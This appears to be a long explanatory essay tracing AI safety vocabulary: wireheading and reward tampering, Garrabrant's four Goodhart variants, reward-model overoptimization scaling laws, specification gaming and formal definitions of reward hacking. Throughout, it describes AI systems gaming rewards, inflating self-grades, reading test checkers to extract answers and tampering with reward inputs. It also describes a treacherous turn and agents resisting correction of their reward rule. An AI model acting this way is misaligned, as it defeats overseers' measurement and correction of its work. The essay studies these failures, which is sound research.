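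The paper distinguished false data from noisy data. If a camera misreads one room in ten at random, the errors tend to average out over many visits. A taped camera is wrong in the same direction every time, so more visits only make the robot surer of a false conclusion. It helps to have information about a room that comes from somewhere else, which researchers call decoupled feedback. The paper compared several ways of learning and judged two to be safest because of how their feedback loops work: learning values from stories, and letting the agent see its reward only some of the time. Amodei and colleagues had recommended the second method for a different problem, scalable oversight.

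Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, thanked the philosopher Toby Ord for the initial idea of distinguishing types of "wireheading", a word they put in quotation marks. In 2019 they replaced that report with a paper on a narrower term, "reward tampering". The revised version of that paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), limits the term to inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. It explicitly excludes the "gaming" of a reward function that the agent leaves alone. The robot that keeps re-entering a clean room is therefore gaming its reward, and the other two cheats are tampering.

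The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning can't express tampering, because it treats the reward function as fixed. Everitt and colleagues added a variable for the function that the machine is actually running at each moment, and kept it separate from the one its designers intended. They then drew causal influence diagrams, in which solid arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. Such a path exists if the robot's actions can affect the stored rule and the stored rule affects its points. Removing the path removes the incentive, however clever the robot is. But the presence of a path doesn't prove that there is an incentive.

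Everitt and colleagues use the example of a grid in which an agent earns one point for every diamond in a goal area and loses one for every rock. Suppose there are three rocks and one diamond, and the agent can reverse the rule. An ordinary agent reverses it, pushes in the rocks and collects three points at each step instead of one. They also analysed an agent that scores every imagined future by its current rule. This agent counts three rocks in the goal area as minus three points, even if it has reversed the rule, so it fetches the diamond.

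Yudkowsky used the same reasoning in 2001 when he imagined an AI alarmed at the thought of its own runaway pleasure counter. Everitt and colleagues credited the method to Dewey, Orseau and Ring, and others, citing work from as early as 2007. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes a similar remedy, model lookahead, and compares it to a person who would enjoy a drug once addicted but doesn't want to become an addict. But if the designers made a mistake in the present rule, an agent that judges everything by that rule has a reason to stop them from correcting it, and Everitt and colleagues count preventing an update as tampering too.

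Using the present rule doesn't help with the taped camera either, because the rule is applied to the camera's picture, which shows no mess. Everitt and colleagues therefore treated the delusion box as a separate problem and renamed it to describe tampering with the reward function's inputs. Eurisko's cheating rule seems to belong here as well, since it falsified the list of discoverers without changing the scoring.

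For input tampering, they pointed to Hibbard's proposal that an agent should score its model of the world instead of its observations. Putting tape over the camera lens doesn't make the office in the agent's model any cleaner. Hibbard said he avoids methamphetamine for a similar reason. He predicts from his model of the world that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. The approach requires an accurate model, but he thought that an agent without a good one would have simpler and more serious problems, like a man who might shoot himself because he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

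*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that an agent cannot learn which part of the world its reward is about. Every point the robot has received is equally consistent with people wanting clean rooms and with people wanting points to be sent. No observation refutes the second idea, so a capable agent may come to act on it and take control of sending the points. If this is right, Everitt and Hutter's proposal to treat reward as evidence faces the same problem, which is presumably why they also constrained the agent's actions.

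### Sorting the terms on the forums

While researchers were developing the vocabulary of tampering, forum writers kept arguing about the word "wireheading". Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, denied that it names a natural category. He imagined an AI that earns reward whenever a human tester presses a button, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like wireheading, but if the tester is a meddling government inspector whom the AI's owners want to get rid of, the trick is what they want. The software and its behaviour are the same in both cases, and only the owners' wishes differ.

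Even so, his later post *Defining AI wireheading* defines an agent as wireheading if it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure its intended goal instead of pursuing that goal. He applied this to an AI that has to raise the air pressure. Rewriting its reward counter is wireheading, and so is building a small dome around every barometer and pumping in air. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide is a disaster but not wireheading, because the AI has changed the air pressure itself and not just the measurement. The boundary is blurry, since the domes could grow until they merged into one around the planet. Armstrong thought the boat that circled endlessly in CoastRunners was probably not wireheading either, because the game was about hitting targets and the program had found an odd way of doing that.

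One commenter under the post writes that they have recently moved away from the term "wireheading". The commenter is probably Everitt, because the comment divides the subject into reward gaming and reward tampering, as his paper does, and Armstrong, replying to a user called tom4everitt, supposed that he had already seen the post. The commenter uses "reward hacking" or "reward corruption" as the broadest term, for any case in which the observed reward differs from the true one. Gaming exploits a flaw in the process that computes the reward, while tampering changes the process. Tampering is further divided by whether the agent changes the reward function, its observations or the preferences of the person giving feedback. According to the commenter, the advantage of these terms is that a reader can tell what "reward function tampering" means without looking up a definition.

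Someone else in the thread asked why anyone should distinguish wireheading from other reward hacking, since the remedy is always a reward that matches the real goal. Another commenter answered that different failures may need different remedies. The robot example supports this answer, because the robot could have overwritten its score even if the reward had matched the real goal perfectly.

The 2022 post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* distinguishes specification gaming or reward hacking, tampering with the inputs to the reward function, and tampering with the function itself. It keeps the older term "wireheading" for tampering with the signal after the function has produced it. Under this scheme, overwriting the score is wireheading but taping over the camera is not. Armstrong's definition does include taping over the camera, so the definitions in two posts on the same site conflict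 on one of the simplest cases. In AISafety.info's *What is wireheading*, an agent is wireheaded if something directly raises a counter in its head that records how satisfied it is, which is closer to the 2022 definition.

In the comments under the 2022 post, one reader proposed grouping all three forms of tampering, because a robot that plans with a model of the world and judges its plans by its current values would reject all of them. A robot that values the absence of rubbish would expect more rubbish after breaking its camera, so it would leave the camera alone. Another reader objected that this depends on what the robot's current values are. Somebody might build them from a language model, which might well give a high rating to a plan described as making one feel amazingly good. Judging plans by current values protects a system only if those values are already about the right things,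 and a learned system's values may not be.

### The old word returns

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Demitri Africa of the UK AI Security Institute and Hans Ethan Ting of Ateneo de Manila University, returned to the original term in November 2025. Like Amodei and colleagues, Africa and Ting treated wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. Their reason for studying it separately was practical: ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specification of the task, while wireheading calls for systems in which the agent doesn't control its reward signal. They thought this distinction was becoming urgent because developers increasingly train language models on the models' own judgments of their work.

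The argument begins with a short proof. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that manipulating the measurement always earns 1, and that honest work earns at most some lower amount *r*. An agent that works honestly now and manipulates the measurement in every later round still loses at least 1 − *r* in the present round, so the best policy is to manipulate from the start. If *r* is 0.2, each honest round loses at least 0.8. The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions, including that a perfect cheat is always available.

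The experiment used two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Africa and Ting trained each model for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was an outside score of the answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from whether the grade determined the reward.

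On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries it reached about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it was not, so the models overrated their summaries even when the grade did not affect their reward, and control of the reward added roughly 0.37. For film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition, and in the honest condition it was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Grade inflation was largest where quality was hardest to judge. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right. The selfgrade condition removed the incentive to answer correctly but did not reward wrong answers,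 since a model could give itself full marks either way.

Africa and Ting acknowledge that their experiment, which used two small models and a very simple cheat, is limited evidence about what larger systems would do. It also may not be an example of wireheading in their own sense. The researchers had made the self-assigned grade the reward, and the models used that rule as written without breaking into anything, which looks like the robot that re-enters its clean room. Basing the reward on an outside score fixed this, and an engineer could equally well describe that fix as a better specification or as taking the reward out of the model's control. The two remedies are much easier to tell apart when a robot tampers with a file than when designers ask a model to mark its own work.

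Africa and Ting also warned that separating the grade from the reward may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understands that people read its grades might inflate them to influence whether its developers release it, even if the grades never affect its reward.

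## What happened to the four variants of Goodhart's law?

Amodei and colleagues listed Goodhart's law as one of six sources of reward hacking. Forum writers treated it as more important, and in 2017 Scott Garrabrant divided it into four variants. Machine-learning researchers later learned to measure one of its effects very precisely, and most of them stopped using the four variants.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which is not Goodhart's wording. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces this version to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Goodhart wrote in 1975 only that a statistical relationship will tend to collapse once people use it for control. This doesn't imply that anybody ends up worse off than if they had left the measure alone. Later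 writers disagree about whether the law describes a relationship breaking down or a result getting worse.

### Garrabrant's four mechanisms

Garrabrant argued that at least four different mechanisms can break a proxy when people optimize for it. He illustrated them with height and basketball.

In the regressional variant, the proxy is the true value plus some noise, and anyone who selects for the proxy also selects for the noise. Suppose a scout wants able players and can see only a trial score, which is ability plus luck. Both vary independently around zero, follow the normal bell curve and have the same variance. The expected ability of a player is then

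score × Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(luck)),

so a player who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2. The other 2 points are probably luck. If luck varied only a third as much as ability, the expected ability would be 3. The scout will be disappointed either way, but a player who scores 6 is still a better bet than one who scores 4.

The extremal variant is worse, because the relationship fails at extreme values. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk. Unlike the scout's problem, the following made-up example involves no luck. Suppose the value of a written answer is *L* − 0.1*L*², where *L* is its length in hundreds of words. Up to 100 words, the second term reduces the value by at most a tenth, so someone who has seen only short answers will conclude that value rises with length. In fact it peaks at 2.5 for an answer of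 500 words, returns to zero at 1,000 words and is −7.5 at 1,500, so choosing the longest of these answers is a serious mistake.

In the causal variant, somebody pursues a goal by changing a proxy that does not cause it. Garrabrant's example was a person who wants to be taller, notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball. His test for this variant was whether the problem disappears when one selects by the proxy instead of changing it, as it does when one looks for tall people by picking basketball players out of a crowd.

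The adversarial variant needs a second agent with a goal of its own, such as an aspiring basketball player who lies about his height. Garrabrant thought this was the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. He also thought it was behind the "treacherous turn", in which an AI does what people want during training, while it lacks the power to take over, and pursues its own aims afterwards. The proxy in this case is good behaviour in training, and the AI has a reason to behave well then whatever its goals are.

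Garrabrant also suggested remedies. For the regressional variant, the scout should still take the top scorer and look for a better-correlated measure. For the extremal variant, it helps to choose an option that scores high but not so high that it lies far from anything seen before. For the causal variant, one can check whether the proxy causes the goal, though Garrabrant said he couldn't think of a good example of this variant in AI. Keeping the measure secret may work against human adversaries, but he doubted that it would work against a superintelligent one.

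### What the paper changed

In MIRI's 2018 announcement of the paper, Garrabrant credited David Manheim with helping to write up the taxonomy in more detail. The paper describes a "regulator" who wants to increase a goal *G* but can see only a metric *M*, so the regulator permits only states of the world in which *M* is above some threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant defined a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between the goal and the metric to collapse. This definition is closer to Goodhart's original wording than to the popular version of his law.

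They then subdivided three of the variants. An extremal failure may come from "model insufficiency", when someone learned too simple a rule from a limited range, as in the example of answer length. It may also come from a "change in regime", when the rule was right within that range but the world works differently outside it. For instance, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above a certain altitude.

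Their three causal cases differ in what the regulator interferes with. If a teacher trains general test-taking skill, a common cause of scores on two tests, scores on one become a poorer guide to scores on the other. The regulator may also interfere with a step between the goal and the metric, or set the metric directly, like a teacher who changes the grades. Manheim and Garrabrant turned Garrabrant's test into a strict rule, under which a regulator who overlooks a common cause but only selects may suffer worse regressional or extremal effects, but not causal ones.

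The adversarial variant became two families. In "adversarial misalignment", an agent knows which metric the regulator will select on and arranges for high scores to coincide with its own goal. In "Cobra effects", the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras.

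These definitions are more exact than the post's, which is what Carnap wanted from a replacement. However, the paper leaves out the remedies and the treacherous turn. Most of its examples are about teachers, wind and public policy, and AI alignment appears mainly in the introduction and conclusion.

### Gold rewards and proxy rewards

By 2022 developers were training language models against a proxy that they could not write down. They showed people pairs of answers, asked which was better, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. The language model then learned to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The reward model predicts people's judgments imperfectly, so pushing its score ever higher should eventually make the answers worse.

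To find out when this happens, researchers would have to ask people for fresh judgments at every stage, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and treated its scores as the truth. Schulman had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Their "gold" model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those judgments. They could then optimize against a proxy and check the gold score at any point.

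They optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers to a question and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself is trained to get higher scores from the proxy.

Gao and colleagues also had to measure the amount of optimization, and they started from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero for a language model that has not changed, and it grows as the model comes to favour answers it would rarely have given before. For best-of-*n* sampling it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, in units called nats, which gives about 0.2 for the better of two answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. They used the square root of the KL divergence, *d*, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance.

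The gold score rose at first and then fell, and a simple formula fitted each method:

- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

*R* is the gold score relative to the starting model, α controls the initial rise, and β controls how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-*n* formula is the one from the made-up example about answer length, where α was 1 and β was 0.1. The peak is at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance all the gains are gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it in a new experiment with *n* up to 60,000. They acknowledged that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start, where its slope becomes infinite.

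Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger language model did better overall, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance *d*. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling, so *d* is useful only for comparing runs of the same method.

### Fitting the variants to the curve

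Gao and colleagues discussed all four of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants. They linked the regressional variant to α. The proxy score rose roughly in a straight line with *d*, and the gold score's initial slope was lower, as one would expect if some of the optimization selected for noise. They also proved the formula behind the scout's example, which implies that under this variant alone the gold score would never fall while the proxy rose. The gold score did fall, and they attributed most of the fall, and so most of β, to the extremal variant, meaning that optimization pushed the answers away from the kind the proxy was trained on.

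Distinguishing the extremal variant from the regressional one helps predict what retraining the proxy will do. If developers stop *k* times on the way to distance *d* to train a new proxy on fresh judgments, and α and β stay the same throughout, the final gold score rises by β*d* log *k*. With β at 0.1 and *d* at 5, four stages would add about 0.7. Retraining therefore reduces the extremal loss but not the regressional one, which stays in α. A researcher who knew only that "Goodhart's law" applied would have had no reason to expect this, though it is an extrapolation from the formula and not an experimental result.

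Gao and colleagues treated the causal variant as a generalization of the regressional one and expected the two to look alike in their data. In their example, long answers tend to be good because informative answers are long. The proxy learns to reward length, so optimization makes answers longer but no better. Treating the variants this way leaves out the distinction that Manheim and Garrabrant drew between selecting and intervening. Best-of-*n* sampling only selects among answers the model would have written anyway, so by the 2018 definitions an overlooked common cause can't produce a causal failure there. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes and can teach it to pad its answers. Comparing the two methods might have isolated the causal variant, but Gao and colleagues did not use their comparison for this.

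Gao and colleagues left out the adversarial variant because, they wrote, their models were not powerful enough to actively manipulate the proxy. They warned that the scaling laws might break down for models that were. The language model also had no way to influence the gold model's judgments, because the gold model never changed and had judged all its pairs before optimization began. Human judges, however, can be misled. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without doing so. They call the gap between people's labels and what people really want the main limitation of their study.

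### Why the true reward falls

Gao and colleagues' formulas describe the curve but don't explain it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explained it for small decision problems, such as walking across a grid, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023, published at ICLR 2024). They randomly generated a true reward and a series of proxies, some close to the true reward and others far from it, and optimized each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

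Their explanation is geometric. A policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. Each policy is then a point, and the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction through this solid, and policies farther in that direction earn more. Roughly speaking, training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, and then along that face.

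Suppose that the proxy points due east and the true reward points north-east, 45 degrees away. Each step east adds 1 unit of proxy reward and 0.71 of true reward. If the path meets a wall that runs 30 degrees south of east, each step along it adds 0.87 of proxy reward and 0.26 of true reward. If the wall runs 60 degrees south of east, each step adds 0.5 of proxy reward but reduces true reward by 0.26. Whether true reward falls therefore depends on the walls as well as on the quality of the proxy. Later walls tend to deflect the path more, so true reward is more likely to fall as optimization continues.

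Garrabrant had used almost the same picture in 2017 to explain the extremal variant. He imagined points whose proxy and goal values tend to rise together, but which must all lie inside a circle. Someone who samples a few points and keeps the one with the highest proxy will usually do well on the goal too. With enough samples, though, they will end up at the edge of the circle, where the proxy is as high as it can be and the goal is only average. By then the boundary determines the result, and the correlation no longer matters. The 2018 paper left the circle out. Karwowski and colleagues cite that paper only for elaborating on Goodhart's law, so they may well have found their explanation without knowing of Garrabrant's.

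They derived a stopping rule from the picture, which Garrabrant had not done. If designers know that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy, they can stop training as soon as the proxy gain per step drops below sin θ times its full rate. For 45 degrees the limit is 0.71, so training would continue along the gentler wall and stop at the steeper one. The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of problem, because it guards against the worst case. For example, if the true reward had pointed south-east, it would have kept rising along the steeper wall, where the rule stops training. The rule also requires designers to know how wrong their proxy could be.

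### When the noise is extreme

Garrabrant called the regressional variant by far the most benign of the four. This is true when the proxy's error follows a bell curve, but other kinds of error can be much worse. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) kept the assumption that the proxy is true value plus error, but studied heavy-tailed error, in which very large errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. During training, developers usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model, hoping that a model that stays close to it can't exploit the proxy much.

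Suppose that one time in a thousand a model gives an answer that the proxy overrates by 10,000 points. This raises the average proxy score by 10. The KL divergence from the original model depends on how often that model would have given such an answer. If the chance was one in a million, the divergence is only about 0.006 nats, and it would be smaller still for errors that are larger and rarer in the same proportion. If the chance shrinks exponentially with the size of the error, the divergence is about 10 nats. When the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, a model can therefore reach an unlimited proxy score with almost no KL divergence, while its answers are no better than before. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty on KL divergence makes the true value rise without limit.

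Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. This suggests that the catastrophe was not an immediate risk for those models, although the proof that light tails prevent it assumes independent errors, which they thought unrealistic. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) offers a possible remedy. It replaces KL divergence with the related Rényi divergence and proves that this keeps the proxy score bounded for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

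Researchers who study tails have also begun to sort Goodhart effects by what happens to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi use four categories. An effect is "no Goodhart" if the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum, "benign" if the correlation fades but the goal still reaches its maximum, "weak" if the goal gets stuck below its maximum, and "strong" if the goal falls to its minimum. The scout's bell-curve example is benign. They also showed that a strong effect can occur when the error depends on the goal, and that in their example a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, the reverse of what one might expect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses similar categories to argue for limits on how hard anyone should optimize general-purpose AI.

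Unlike Garrabrant's, this scheme indicates how bad things will get. But it doesn't identify what a designer should repair, because noise, a wall, a false causal belief or a dishonest agent could each produce a weak effect.

### Recent curves

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean law for how the curve depends on the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, this law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. Because of the logarithm, extra data helps little. If every comparison were relevant to every question, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would raise the possible gain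 by only about 9%. Developers can use the law to decide how far to optimize without a gold model, which they normally don't have.

The same pattern has appeared in new settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) takes the formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning and fits it to methods that have no separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward is a grader's score against a list of criteria. When the researchers tested a model on medical questions unlike those it had trained on, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

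Other cases fit the rise-and-fall pattern less well. The system in *Better Call Reward* (2026) learned to answer legal questions under a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so there was no peak at which to stop. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compares three faults in language models. Excessive length produced the familiar rise and fall. For flattery, the proxy and true performance diverged only after long training, and for code that exploited its tests, true performance fell abruptly below its starting level. A rising curve can also hide a problem. The simulated robots in *CriticHack* (2026) became more successful at their task while one kind of failure became more common.

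The falling half of the curve also connects to the forums' older scenarios. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied an agent that knows its environment and optimizes a fixed proxy defined over outcomes. They proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will probably cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, acting at random is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount makes it useful. The most important condition is that optimizing an arbitrary goal would be far worse than acting at random. This seems plausible for a superintelligent robot, which might rearrange the whole world, but much less plausible for a program that writes summaries.

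### What the curve leaves out

Researchers in 2026 still cite Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy, but few use it. Aouad and colleagues cite it and define overoptimization as the stage at which more proxy reward means less true reward, which excludes the regressional variant. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant for the popular version of the law. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) classifies its main theorem as regressional, but explains that term as a correlation that breaks at the optimum. In the 2018 paper, the regressional variant involves only a noisy relationship between the proxy and the goal, and the highest scorer remains the best choice.

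Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) include all four variants in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, a study of AI agents that cheat on computing tasks. They give the best reason for keeping the taxonomy, which is that each variant calls for a different remedy. But they define the extremal variant as the case where, past a threshold, more optimization makes the true result worse. This describes how the result changes but omits the unfamiliar conditions that explained why it changes. They suggest labelling each case of cheating with its variant, but leave that for future work.

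Measurement has clearly been useful. Nobody could have worked out from the forum post how many comparisons to collect or when to stop training, and the work on heavy tails corrected the post's view of the regressional variant. Researchers gained this precision by studying cases in which the true reward is a fixed, computable function and the proxy is a flawed copy of it. The causal and adversarial variants do not fit easily into such studies. Observing the causal variant requires tracking what causes what, which a single score does not record. The adversarial variant requires an agent that can respond to how people measure it.

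Few papers study the causal variant under its own name. Hal Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests whether standard learning methods can handle a simple problem in which an agent has to separate the effects of its own actions from changes with other causes. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this problem metric manipulation. Garrabrant thought that most AI did not act in settings where this mattered. This was reasonable in 2017 but is harder to defend for agents that edit files and run programs. An agent told to add unit tests, which are small programs that check code, can write tests that pass without improving the code. Belenky and colleagues use this example for the causal variant, and it is a better AI example than any Garrabrant could think of.

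The loss of the adversarial variant matters more, because it was the closest to the forums' original worry. Gao and colleagues omitted it on the grounds that models were too weak, but that reason is now out of date. In the collection that Belenky and colleagues analysed, some agents read the program that would check their work and extracted the expected answers. The agents had been told to cheat, so this shows that they could, not that they were inclined to. Still, researchers can now study the variant by experiment.

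The adversarial variant has meanwhile reappeared under another name. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) conjecture that above some level of capability an agent moves from a "Goodhart regime", in which it games its evaluation, to a "Campbell regime", in which it degrades the evaluation itself. They call this the first economic formalization of the treacherous turn. Garrabrant had used the adversarial variant to explain the treacherous turn in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper had already named one form of that variant after Campbell. Wang and Huang's related work section cites several economists and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but not Manheim and Garrabrant.

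## What do "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" mean now?

In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind published a list of 30 AI systems that had met their stated objective in a way their designers did not want. She compiled it from several existing lists and invited readers to send in more cases. She called the behaviour "specification gaming", and forum writers have since suggested that her post may be the earliest use of the term.

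The 2016 term "reward hacking" was awkward for such a list because some of the systems had no reward function. Evolutionary algorithms, for example, breed many candidate designs and keep the ones with the highest "fitness" score. In a case from 2002, engineers used evolution to produce a circuit that oscillates, and they got one that picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers. This failure is similar to that of the boat that circled in CoastRunners. A "specification" can be a reward function, a fitness function or any other written objective, so "specification gaming" covers both the circuit and the boat.

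Krakovna admitted that specification gaming was "a somewhat vague category". She meant it for clear hacks, not merely poor solutions, and she decided herself which submissions qualified for her list of examples. The list was still easy to use. She found that people who heard of one case usually answered that the designer could just close the loophole, and that this answer was much less convincing when they saw 50 cases. She estimated that she had spent about ten hours on the list.

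In 2019 Krakovna co-wrote a post that sorted such problems under Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law. It compares an objective at several stages: what the designers want, the best proxy they could express, the proxy they wrote down, and the code that runs. Specification gaming and side effects arise when the designers write down a worse proxy than they could have, and the post calls both extremal. In the boat race, following the track is a local peak in the score and circling is a higher one. With side effects, the score is flat because the robot earns the same whether or not the vase breaks. Tampering is causal because it exploits the difference between the written objective and the running code. Krakovna could not assign the adversarial variant to one stage because an adversary can exploit a gap at any of them.

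This attempt to connect two vocabularies had a practical use, because remedies that make a system take its proxy less literally don't stop it from editing the code. Krakovna had hoped readers would propose other ways to match the terms, but few did. She concluded that connecting different classifications of safety problems was less valuable than she had thought.

### DeepMind's wider definition

In *Specification gaming*, an article on DeepMind's website, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". By then they had about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. If the blocks are the same size, the bottom face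 ends up equally high either way, so flipping the block earns the same reward as stacking it.

Flipping the block is a failure if the researchers want stacked blocks, but a good result if they only want to know how well a learning algorithm finds high scores. Krakovna and colleagues compared it with a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. They placed the two on one spectrum of unexpected solutions and said there was no objective way to distinguish them. Whether a behaviour is a hack depends on what people intended, so two people with different intentions can disagree about the same behaviour.

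Krakovna and colleagues also used "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The reward for moving forward may have been sensible, but the designers had wrongly assumed that the simulator's physics would rule out sliding. They also included reward tampering, reasoning that any specification must exist physically somewhere, as a file on a computer or as preferences in a person's head. For instance, a navigation system might learn to nudge people towards destinations that are easier to reach, because that makes their preferences easier to satisfy.

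The 2019 post had treated specification gaming and tampering as separate problems. Everitt and colleagues, three of whom worked on the DeepMind article, also distinguish "gaming" from tampering. So within about a year, some of the same people used "gaming" both for one kind of failure and for a broader category that included it.

### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave what they called the first formal definition of reward hacking. The paper treats "gaming" and "hacking" as equivalent, and counts reward tampering as a special case. The conference's page has "gaming" in the title and "hacking" in the abstract, and the version in the proceedings is called *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A drawing in that version labels a proxy "gameable" that its caption calls hackable.

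The definition compares a proxy with the true reward. It concerns the *expected return* of each policy, meaning the total reward the policy earns on average. If J₁ is the expected return under the proxy and J₂ the expected return under the true reward, the two are hackable when there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

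Skalse and colleagues illustrated this with a household robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the robot's reward may leave some rooms out. Three possible policies are enough to show how two such proxy rewards differ.

| Rooms the robot cleans | Proxy that counts only the attic | Proxy that counts attic and bedroom | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
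| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Attic and bedroom | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 and the true reward falls from 2 to 1. The proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable. It sometimes gives a better policy the same score as a worse one, as when the robot switches from the attic to the bedroom and kitchen, but across all eight combinations of rooms the robot could clean, it never gives a worse policy a higher score than a better one.

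The proxy that looked safe is hackable if the robot can choose at random. Suppose the robot cleans the attic and bedroom 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing. It then earns 1.2 on average under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 1 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward, so switching from that to the random policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

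The paper's main theorem generalizes this. When the set of policies includes all random mixtures of actions, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. Each policy can be pictured as a point and each reward function as a direction, as Karwowski and colleagues later did for Goodhart's law. If two directions differ, some small step always goes forward along one and backward along the other, and a robot that can adjust its probabilities freely can take that step. Restricting the robot to policies that are already close to the best under the proxy does not help, because it can still take small steps in every direction among them.

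With a finite list of policies, such as the eight combinations of rooms, the robot can't change its policy in arbitrarily small steps. Skalse and colleagues proved that in this case every true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently. So the definition permits useful simplifications only when something limits what the system can do.

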